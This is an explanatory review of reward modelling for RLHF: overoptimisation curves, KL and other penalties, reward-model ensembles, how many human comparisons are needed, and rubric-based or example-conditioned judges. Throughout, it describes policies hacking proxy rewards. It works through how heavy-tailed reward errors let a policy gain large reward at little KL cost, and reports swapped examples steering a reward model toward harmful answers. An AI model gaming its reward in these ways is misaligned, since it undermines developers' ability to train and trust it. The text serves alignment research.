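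If the two variances are equal, half the gain in the proxy score is real, and the gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may score length highly even when extra length no longer helps. The researchers say very long answers were a problem in their other experiments.

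### What the 2026 study changes

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, but found no simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000, their proxies were hardly better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, look for the missing formula. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each proxy they found the value of $n$, up to 8,192, at which best-of-$n$ gave the highest gold score. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, their theory says that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

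$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Gao's curves describe what happens as a developer optimises harder against one reward model. The new formula concerns how high the peak of such a curve can be, given the data. It implies that the limit on KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising the limit by only about 2.3. Setting the limit lower than the formula implies misses possible gains, and setting it higher risks overoptimisation.

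The experiments clearly support slow growth, but their evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the four tests with that proxy. The square root fit better with larger proxies and noiseless labels.

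The theory also gives an upper limit on what a handful of comparisons can achieve. The gain is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \log(1 + 2pM)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of answer quality and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that would suit a given prompt. If $p$ is one in a thousand, five comparisons allow a gain of at most 0.14 standard deviations, and 5,000 allow up to 2.2. The theory assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of any other, so comparisons only help with the answers that were in them. A pretrained reward model can generalise to other answers, so the limit doesn't apply directly to one.

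### A reward model in place of people

Both studies replace raters with a large reward model, and an example from Gao and colleagues shows the problem. They asked a policy "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and selected answers with a small proxy:

| Answers drawn, $n$ | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
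| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, described as swirling air | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, described as a road defect that lets in water | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy passed over the right answer, a sponge, and selected a tornado. But the gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, and anyone who knows the riddle would disagree. By the study's measure, going from 10 answers to 30,000 was an improvement.

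Laidlaw and colleagues also used a larger reward model as the true reward in their language-model experiment, but they didn't train a policy on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too. Gold and proxy models may also share mistakes, in which case the gap between their scores understates the gap between the proxy's scores and people's judgements. Gao and colleagues add that their setup leaves out another source of error, the difference between what raters choose and what they want.

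The general pattern of a rise followed by a fall is well supported, because OpenAI's researchers found it with human raters. The exact formulas and the position of the peak have much less support for human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends Gao's reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula also fits these methods, but GPT-4 was the judge, and a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work. They also didn't train any policies, and only selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had written.

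### Do the remedies work?

The KL penalty is the standard protection, and it made a large difference in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment. Their starting policy had a true reward of 16.37, as measured by the larger reward model. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it slightly, to 16.81. They chose the best penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do.

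In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a policy at a given KL divergence had the same gold score with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it by hand, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The penalty can also fail completely if the reward function makes extremely large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, a policy can earn unlimited reward without being any better than the starting model. Suppose that errors above 10,000 points occur in one answer in 100 million. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise answers as before, has a KL divergence of only about 0.13, but its average reward rises by at least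 100.

This trick gains little when errors are normally distributed. Moving 1% of answers to errors of more than ten standard deviations requires a KL divergence of about 0.48 and raises the average error by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found errors consistent with the safer kind, but they don't expect this to hold for every future source of reward.

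Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a different penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence. If training makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of that ratio, 6.9, whereas the chi-squared penalty depends on the ratio itself. It therefore discourages answers the starting model would almost never give much more strongly than the KL penalty does. In their language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty reached 16.94, against 16.81 for KL. That difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs, but the chi-squared results were more consistent.

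Hugging Face leaves the KL penalty off by default, citing studies that mostly trained models on reasoning problems where a program could check the final answer. A bad answer can much more easily score well on a hand-written length function or a reward model fitted to a few labels, so these studies are weak evidence for dropping the penalty with such rewards.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. One version subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their average. If three models score one answer 2, 2 and 2 and another 5, 0 and 1, both answers average 2, but their adjusted scores are 2 and −0.16. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining scores cautiously in ways like this removed overoptimisation in best-of-$n$ selection. With PPO, it reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small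 KL penalty removed it completely.

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used preference data from people instead of labels from another model, were more pessimistic. Combining reward models helped, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs, but they all shared some mistakes. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and chat assistants overused stock formats. An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make. This is a particular worry with only a few labels, because every model would learn from the same ones and have the same gaps.

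*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against every reward function that is sufficiently correlated with the true one. The developer has to estimate how strong that correlation is, and a few scored answers allow only a rough estimate.

Fresh labels deal with the cause more directly. The developer pauses training, asks raters to compare the current policy's answers, and trains a new reward model that includes them. Gao and colleagues calculate what this could achieve if the training is divided into $k$ equal stages with new labels for each:

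$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gold score in a single stage peaks at 1.36, when $d$ is 2.72. Two stages covering the same distance would reach 2.30. This calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test it experimentally, and they expect the benefit to disappear if the stages become too short. New labels also don't reduce the loss from random noise in the proxy's scores.

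With a hand-written function, there is no reward model to retrain, so the developer has to read the policy's outputs and change the rule or the training settings. In Mukherjee's run, this was necessary within the first 1% of the dataset.

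## How much do more human comparisons help?

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, but each further gain takes many more comparisons than the one before. In three studies from 2020 to 2022, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. Accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly, so guessing gets 50%. These findings concern reward models fitted to labels, not hand-written functions.

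### One or two points per doubling

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. With all the data, a 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single person.

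In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to answer questions by searching the web, and collected about 21,500 comparisons of its answers. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They trained their final reward models on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. Doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by only about 0.4.

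Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, went a step further and fitted a formula. Their raters chatted with one of Anthropic's models and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. For reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, trained on up to about 96,000 of these comparisons, accuracy was roughly

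$$0.72 + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000} + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}}$$

where $D$ is the number of comparisons and $P$ the number of parameters. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. Elsewhere in it, though, Bai and colleagues write that log(64) is about 4.2, which is true of natural logarithms (in base 10 it would be 1.8). With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds $0.015 \times 0.693$, or about one point, which is close to OpenAI's figure.

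| Study | Task | Gain from doubling the data | Gain from doubling the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Nakano and colleagues | Long answers with references | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Bai and colleagues | Helpfulness in chat | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |

On a curve like this, going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000 helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. At 1.1 points per doubling, OpenAI's researchers would have had to go from 64,000 comparisons to about 1.5 million to gain another five points. Raters had already spent thousands of hours on the 64,000.

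The studies differ on whether data or model size matters more, so none of these numbers is a general law. When Bai and colleagues trained their own models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, they no longer found a regular trend. Accuracy followed quite different patterns in models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and they could only guess why.

### What the formula gives for eight comparisons

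Suppose a developer has eight comparisons and a model with $10^{11}$ parameters. With natural logarithms, the formula gives

$$0.72 + 0.015 \ln\left(\frac{8}{80{,}000}\right) = 0.72 - 0.138 \approx 0.58$$

So the reward model would predict 58% of a rater's choices, against 50% for guessing. The base of the logarithm matters a lot this far out:

| Comparisons | Accuracy, natural logarithm | Accuracy, base 10 |
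| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 58% | 66% |
| 800 | 65% | 69% |
| 80,000 | 72% | 72% |
| 8 million | 79% | 75% |

The 58% illustrates how slowly accuracy grows, but nobody measured it by training a model on eight comparisons. It was extrapolated from a rough fit, made on a dataset of tens of thousands of comparisons, down by a factor of 10,000. The formula gives 55% for a single comparison and falls to chance (50%) only at about a thirtieth of a comparison, which makes no sense.

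There are two other reasons to doubt that eight labels produced those eight points. Bai and colleagues first trained the models on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, so the models may have started above 50% before seeing any of the raters' choices. They also measured the accuracies partway through a single pass over a large dataset, and a developer with only eight labels would train differently. Experiments that used only a few dozen examples are better evidence.

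### Tens of millions of pairs

By 2025 the largest public efforts used far more comparisons. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs of answers, each with the preferred answer marked, and trained eight reward models on 26 million of them. The two largest models had about 8 billion parameters, and the better of them averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the new model scored 77.3 and the earlier one 64.2.

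Most of those 26 million labels are not human choices. In the first stage, which produced about a million pairs, people checked some of the labels under a strict protocol, and language models labelled others after reading similar pairs that people had already checked. These language models were judges given labelled examples, used here to make training data for a reward model. The researchers then looked for human-checked pairs that their current reward model got wrong, and labelled more pairs like those. The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs with no human labelling. A pair kept its existing label if that label matched the reward model's ranking, and otherwise language models decided the label.

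The number of pairs alone can't explain the improvement. In tests on an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not produce a better model than the researchers' starting model. But about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to outperform the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

A smaller experiment, on one round of the first stage, separated the kinds of curation. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, whereas filtering by people raised it by 2.3. How the people worked also made a difference:

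| What raters had to work with | Gain over the starting model |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| The same, plus notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| The full protocol, including search engines and other tools | 3.2 points |

The three groups contained different pairs, and before curation the models they produced differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point difference could therefore be noise, but the 3.2-point difference is too large.

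Bad labels seem to be a large part of the problem with uncurated data. When Liu and colleagues also trained on pairs their pipeline had discarded, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, the average rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

Random mistakes are less harmful because they tend to cancel out as data accumulate. When Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels from a Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, the achievable reward still grew with more data, along much the same slow curve. Mistakes that lean the same way don't cancel out, so a reward model learns them as if they were preferences. This probably explains why the 12 million extra pairs didn't help, although Liu and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly.

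Whether more data appears to help also depends on the test. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the many high-scoring models represented rather little progress.

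They also cite a concurrent study by Wang and colleagues, which found that more data kept improving reward models on objective preferences but not on subjective ones. If that result holds up, collecting more comparisons is unlikely to be enough to capture raters' tastes faithfully. Disagreement between raters also limits how well a reward model can predict their choices, however much data it has.

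Some developers still use far fewer pairs. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, was trained on 82,000 pairs, about half as many as Bai and colleagues collected in 2022 for helpfulness and harmlessness combined.

### Which comparisons are worth collecting?

Pukdee and colleagues held the number of comparisons fixed to see what else matters. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, trained a simple scoring layer for each on top of the same frozen language model, and tested all four versions on general instructions from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Two of the datasets focus on safety, and their comparisons were less closely related to the test answers. Comparisons from another, SHP, were the most closely related, but UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave the best accuracy because their preferences were more clear-cut.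 Training pairs from the same dataset as the test would be expected to do well, but the experiment shows that the usefulness of 10,000 comparisons for the same purpose can vary considerably between datasets.

The gap can be much larger than a few points. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A helpful answer to a request for a bank robbery plan is harmful, so more helpfulness comparisons would only make the model more confidently wrong about harmlessness. Training on both kinds of comparisons fixed most of the problem, especially in larger models.

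New subject matter is easier for a reward model to handle. OpenAI trained its 6.7-billion-parameter reward model only on comparisons of Reddit post summaries, but the model agreed with raters on 66.5% of comparisons of news summaries, almost as often as raters agreed with one another (66.9%). Raters apparently valued much the same things in both kinds of summary.

Some of the gains that researchers attribute to more comparisons may also come from more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues grew their dataset from 600 comparisons to 300,000 by going from two prompts to 1,000, always with 300 comparisons per prompt. Their curve therefore can't show the effect of adding comparisons for the same few prompts.

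Collecting only good answers to compare can also hurt, even though those are what the policy should produce. In experiments for *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), removing some of the lower-scoring answers made the reward model less accurate, because fewer of the remaining pairs differed in the ways the test measured. Pairs can also be too easy if the reward model can pick the better answer by its fluency. To prevent this, *Nemotron-Cascade* includes pairs in which a weaker model wrote the good answer and a stronger model wrote the bad one, for example because the stronger model was given a slightly off-topic prompt.

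A reward model can remain biased toward longer summaries even after training on tens of thousands of human comparisons. OpenAI's researchers tested one such model by asking people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

The most useful comparisons for training a policy are often between its own recent answers. When both summaries came from a policy that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, the reward models matched raters' choices only 62% of the time. Training pushes a policy towards high-scoring answers, and Bai and colleagues similarly found that accuracy fell when both answers had high scores, and fell further as the scores rose. They suggest that good answers are harder to tell apart, that the training data contain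 few of them, and that two good answers will usually have similar scores.

They addressed this by collecting fresh data. For about five weeks, they retrained the reward model and the policy roughly weekly, had raters compare the new policies' answers, and added those comparisons to the dataset. This produced 22,000 more comparisons and a policy that raters liked considerably better. The larger dataset might have explained the improvement, so they also ran experiments with the amount of data held fixed. The results suggested that fresh answers helped.

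### Getting more out of each comparison

A single choice doesn't show how strongly the rater preferred one answer. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to infer this from signals such as how quickly the rater decided, since people tend to choose faster when the difference is obvious. If a rater strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, the developer can infer that B is probably better than C, even though nobody compared the two.

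Some people are just slow readers, so the method only compares times within a group, such as choices by the same rater. It sorts the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. For two comparisons, let $s_1$ be the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in the faster one, and $s_2$ the gap in the slower one. Training raises

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

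If the reward gap is 1.7 for the faster choice and 0.5 for the slower one, the formula gives a probability of 0.42. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.17, so the reward model learns to put the larger gap on the faster choice. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is the same for both arrangements. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry probability.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method in simulations, where they knew the true scores, and it matched standard training with 61% to 83% of the data. On real comparisons of language model answers, it needed about 30% fewer pairs to reach the same RewardBench performance. But response times didn't work on the real comparisons, and the 30% reduction relied on how much several raters agreed about each pair. If three people judge every pair, 700 pairs take 2,100 judgements, so the method saves nothing for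 a developer who would otherwise have paid one rater to judge each of 1,000 pairs.

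## Can a pretrained model learn raters' wishes from a few examples?

A few dozen comparisons can make a pretrained model slightly better at judging answers, but in the experiments so far, most of its accuracy came from earlier training. Developers can put the comparisons in a judge model's prompt, have a language model turn them into a written rubric, or train a reward model that takes examples as part of its input.

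### Why a few examples might be enough

A language model's training text contains many reviews, corrections, complaints and arguments about what makes writing good. Most chat models have also been trained further to give answers that people like. Such a model doesn't need new labels to learn that raters dislike invented facts, so the examples only have to indicate which of the standards it has already learned apply.

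A small calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose pretraining has narrowed the possibilities to 1,000 kinds of rater, all equally likely, and each comparison splits the remaining candidates evenly. If raters never make mistakes, ten comparisons are enough to find the right kind, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If raters go against their own standards a quarter of the time, each comparison provides only

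$$1 + 0.25 \log_2 0.25 + 0.75 \log_2 0.75 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

of information, and the developer needs at least 53 or so. That is still tiny next to the tens of thousands of comparisons behind an ordinary reward model. But the 1,000 is an invented number, and if the raters' real standards aren't on the list, more examples will only pick out the closest wrong candidate.

Some evidence suggests that the standards are few. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset that explains each preference with a list of written criteria, usually seven or more. When they deleted a few criteria at random and retrained a reward model on the rest, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points. Many of the criteria evidently repeated one another.

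### From 70 comparisons to a rubric

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, claim that 70 comparisons can replace millions. In their method, Auto-Rubric, a language model (Qwen3-32B) writes a rubric based on human comparisons from HelpSteer3, a public dataset. A judge model then gets that rubric in its prompt whenever it compares new answers. The method doesn't change any model's parameters.

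For each comparison, Qwen3-32B receives the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, and proposes criteria that would explain the choice. A judge then applies those criteria to the same two answers. If it picks the answer the rater chose, the criteria go into a pool. If not, Qwen3-32B revises them and the judge tries again, for up to ten rounds.

After every ten comparisons, an algorithm selects a compact and varied set from the pool. It first converts each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers, so that criteria with similar meanings have similar vectors. It then measures the variety of a set of $n$ criteria by its "coding rate":

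$$C = \frac{1}{2} \log \det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n} E^\top E\right)$$

The columns of $E$ are the vectors, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. If every vector has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion, whose vector is at right angles to the first, raises it to 1.10. The algorithm repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises the rate most.

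By the sixth batch, new criteria no longer raised the coding rate, and the procedure stopped after the seventh, at 70 comparisons. Xie and colleagues conclude that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences. But the coding rate depends only on the wording of the criteria, not on the labels. The early stop shows that Qwen3-32B's new criteria had begun to repeat earlier ones, which could happen whether or not they captured what the raters wanted.

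Passing the judge's test is also weak evidence. Qwen3-32B eventually explained 95.8% of HelpSteer3 comparisons, but a judge choosing at random would pick the right answer at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Checking the criteria against the label did improve accuracy on new answers, compared with revising them blindly. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, accuracy rose from 85.79% to 88.11% on one benchmark, RM-Bench, but by only 0.29 points on another, RewardBench 2.

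Finally, the method groups the selected criteria under five headings: factual accuracy and consistency, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity and structure, thorough coverage, and faithfulness to narrative and context. Each heading contains specific checks. A sensible person could have written most of these headings and checks without seeing any comparisons.

With this rubric, a Qwen3-8B judge scored 80.91% on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which a model must pick the best of four answers. A reward model of the same size, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20%.

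### How much did the comparisons add?

Xie and colleagues also tested the same judges with other instructions. One set came from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, and used no labelled examples. Another came from Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that also turns comparisons into written principles. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks.

| What the judge received | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude 4 Sonnet |
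| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No examples or rubric | 81.84% | 82.47% | 86.33% |
| Five labelled examples | 79.32% | 81.49% | 85.15% |
| Arena-Hard's instructions | 82.25% | 82.92% | 87.77% |
| Principles from Inverse Constitutional AI | 84.45% | 83.54% | 87.75% |
| Auto-Rubric's criteria | 84.60% | 86.26% | 88.85% |

The rubric added 2.76 points to Qwen3-8B's average. Without it, the judge already scored about as well as the trained reward model of the same size, which averaged 81.98%. Qwen3-8B's earlier training therefore contributed more than the 70 comparisons did to matching a reward model trained on 26 million. The strongest trained reward model in the paper, which also has 8 billion parameters but was built from Llama, averaged 90.93%.

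Pasting five examples into the prompt made all three judges worse. Xie and colleagues tried it with six judges in total, and only GPT-4o improved, by 0.9 points. The examples may have failed to help the other judges because full conversations contain much more about their own topics than about the raters' standards, which a rubric states directly.

On RewardBench 2 alone, the rubric raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 74.37% to 80.91%. Arena-Hard's instructions raised it to 78.93% without any comparisons, so a better prompt could provide more than two-thirds of that gain. But the same instructions lowered the model's accuracy on the original RewardBench by seven points.

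The judge's reported lead over the trained model on RewardBench 2 probably comes from averaging their scores in different ways. The benchmark's official score weights its six domains equally. Xie and colleagues report Qwen3-32B's results by domain, and their overall scores of 75.55% and 82.27% match an average weighted by the number of prompts in each domain. Equal weights would give 70.9% and 79.4%. The trained model's 78.20%, however, is close to the equally weighted 78.4% that Malik and colleagues report for it. Weighting their domain scores by number of prompts gives about 84.4%. If Xie and colleagues averaged the 8B judge's results as they did the 32B judge's, the trained model was ahead on this benchmark. The judge would still lead by about one point over all four benchmarks.

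The judge also used more computing time, because it reasoned through each RewardBench 2 question ten times and took a majority vote, while an ordinary reward model scores each answer once.

A rubric can't supply judgement that the model lacks. Llama-3.1-8B is the same size as Qwen3-8B, but on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, it scored only 43.80% without the rubric and 45.36% with it.

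When Xie and colleagues learned the rubric from GPT-4's labels, Qwen3-8B averaged 84.42%, almost the same as the 84.60% it averaged with human labels. They present this as a sign that the method is robust, which is true for building a general-purpose judge. But it should concern a developer who wants to capture particular raters' wishes, because a rubric that works equally well whoever supplied the labels probably contains little that is specific to those raters.

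Inverse Constitutional AI nearly matched Auto-Rubric with Qwen3-8B and did better with Qwen3-14B, where it averaged 85.55% against Auto-Rubric's 84.57%. Writing the criteria down seems to help in both methods, but the benefit of Auto-Rubric's more elaborate search varies by judge.

The rubric may be more valuable for training a policy. Xie and colleagues had their rubric judge label pairs of answers, then trained a small chat model on those labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from labelled pairs without a separate reward model. On Arena-Hard, the resulting policy won 54.2% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, while a policy trained on a Skywork reward model's labels won 55.1%. After a correction for style, including length, the figures were 57.0% and 50.3%, which suggests that the rubric put less weight on length. But the Skywork result came from another team's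 experiment, and a language model judged the comparisons. The rubric judge also never scored new answers from the policy during training, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the rubric would resist reward hacking.

### When the model writes its own criteria

Auto-Rubric checks its criteria against raters' choices. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) studied what happens without that check. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu 3 and Qwen3, to judge pairs of answers, then gave each judge a checklist for each pair, written by the original version of the same model. Across four benchmarks, the checklists lowered Tulu 3's average from 55.0% to 52.8% and raised Qwen3's from 74.7% to 75.6%.

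The averages hide large effects in both directions. Kawabata and Sugawara generated five checklists for each pair, had GPT-5 rate the checklists, and selected 300 pairs that had both a good and a bad one. All the pairs came from the hardest part of RM-Bench.

| Checklist | Tulu 3 | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

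A bad checklist can therefore mislead a judge that would otherwise have chosen correctly. GPT-5 rated the checklists partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. A developer without labels couldn't tell good checklists from bad ones this way, so the gain from good checklists would be hard to obtain.

Checklists written by the larger Qwen3-32B raised the averages to 70.4% for Tulu 3 and 78.4% for Qwen3. Xie and colleagues also used Qwen3-32B to write their rubrics, so some of the improvement in their smaller judge may come from the larger model's knowledge rather than the raters' labels. That knowledge can't explain all of the improvement, because Qwen3-32B itself gained 3.8 points from a rubric it had written.

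### Reward models that take examples as input

A reward model normally scores an answer using only the prompt and the answer itself. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained one that also receives labelled comparisons. They attached between one and 16 other comparisons to each training example from a large preference dataset. This trained the model to use examples to predict a choice, and a developer can later change the examples without retraining it.

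For each answer, the model outputs a score and a measure of confidence. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the confidence determines how certain the model is about that probability. The training loss includes a penalty for being too certain, which weakens as the number of examples $N$ grows. The best prediction for the answer that the rater chose is then

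$$\mu^* = \frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best prediction is 91.7% for one example and 99.4% for 16, which correspond to score gaps of 2.4 and 5.1. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has no such optimum for a single comparison.

Accuracy on RM-Bench rose as Hong and colleagues supplied more examples from the same part of the benchmark:

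| Examples | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 60.5% |
| 4 | 65.7% |
| 16 | 67.4% |
| 64 | 70.8% |

The new model's apparently rapid learning starts from a low level. A judge model of the same size scored 70.3% with no examples, and an ordinary reward model scored 70.2%. The new model needed 64 examples to match what they achieved from their earlier training. Its scores also varied widely between runs when it had one example. The standard deviation was 3.5 points, compared with 1.0 for 64 examples.

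Examples had a much stronger effect when they contradicted the usual standards. Hong and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the examples, so that the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers. The model then followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of new pairs. A few dozen examples can therefore teach such a model a preference it would not otherwise have. But a developer who accidentally swaps the columns of preferred and rejected answers in a data file could also end up with a reward model that favours harmful answers.

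They also gave the model eight examples of correct and incorrect reasoning and used it to train a policy on mathematics problems with GRPO. The policy solved 53.8% of test problems, compared with 51.4% when an ordinary reward model supplied the scores and 50.4% when a program checked the final answers. But correctness is the same for everyone, so this doesn't show that eight examples could convey a group's tastes.

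Examples of this kind may be limited in what they can convey. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simplified one-layer network will mispredict some new raters' choices even with unlimited comparisons. The network in effect averages a rater's choices and multiplies the result by a constant learned in training.

Suppose one rater sees a score gap of 1 between two answers and another sees a gap of 3. The first rater chooses the better answer 73% of the time, and the second does so 95% of the time. If we count a choice of the better answer as +1 and a choice of the worse one as −1, their averages are 0.46 and 0.91. Multiplying by 2.16 recovers the gap of 1, but it turns the gap of 3 into 1.96, which predicts 88% instead of 95%. More comparisons make the averages more precise but don't correct the multiplier.

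Sun and colleagues go further than their proof when they say that adapting from comparisons alone is impossible even for expressive networks. A network with more layers could learn a curve in place of the constant. To address the problem, they add the rater's response time, which Kaufmann and colleagues also tried.

### What do the benchmarks measure?

The accuracies in this section come mostly from benchmarks that were not designed to represent any particular group of raters. Malik and colleagues deliberately tested correctness in RewardBench 2 because preferences are subjective. They decided which answers were right in different ways for its six domains:

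| Domain | Basis for the right answer |
| --- | --- |
| Factuality | Two language models agreed on whether each answer was accurate |
| Precise instructions | A program checked a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | Majority voting among answers, followed by a manual check |
| Safety | Rubrics for GPT-4o, followed by a manual check |
| Focus | Wrong answers responded to a slightly altered prompt |
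| Ties | Researchers wrote questions with several right answers, with help from AI |

RM-Bench tests whether style interferes with a reward model's scoring of content. *AdaJudge* (2026) explains that each prompt comes with three right and three wrong answers, one of each in a concise style, in detailed plain text and in detailed text with formatting. Comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. In the hardest ones, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Reward models that had learned to favor elaborate style did badly on these, and *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that even the best had trouble beating chance. If a group of raters did prefer elaborate answers, a reward model that captured their preference would score lower on this benchmark.

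JudgeBench, the last of the four benchmarks, also tests objective correctness. The original *RewardBench* (2024), which has pairs on chat, reasoning and safety, reflects people's preferences more. Many of its pairs come from earlier chatbot evaluations, and people checked the labels. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) points out that RewardBench lacks diverse human preferences. The same paper found that among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

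A high score on these benchmarks therefore means that a judge can recognise accurate, relevant and safe answers, which most raters presumably want. It doesn't show that the judge learned from 70 comparisons what the HelpSteer3 raters in particular wanted, because those raters didn't set the benchmarks' labels. Xie and colleagues tried each of the rubric's five headings separately on held-out comparisons. When the judge preferred one answer under a heading, its choice matched the label 59% to 68% of the time. The five headings worked better together, since removing any one lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 7.1 points.

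### Do a model's defaults match the raters?

If a few examples mostly bring out what a model has already learned, the result depends on how well the model's defaults suit the raters. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where they don't. The researchers translated a request for help with hotwiring a car, along with one safe and one unsafe answer, from English into Hindi and Bodo, a language with far less training data. A reward model ranked the safe answer higher in English and Hindi. In Bodo it ranked the unsafe answer higher, scoring it −2.45 and the safe one −3.64.

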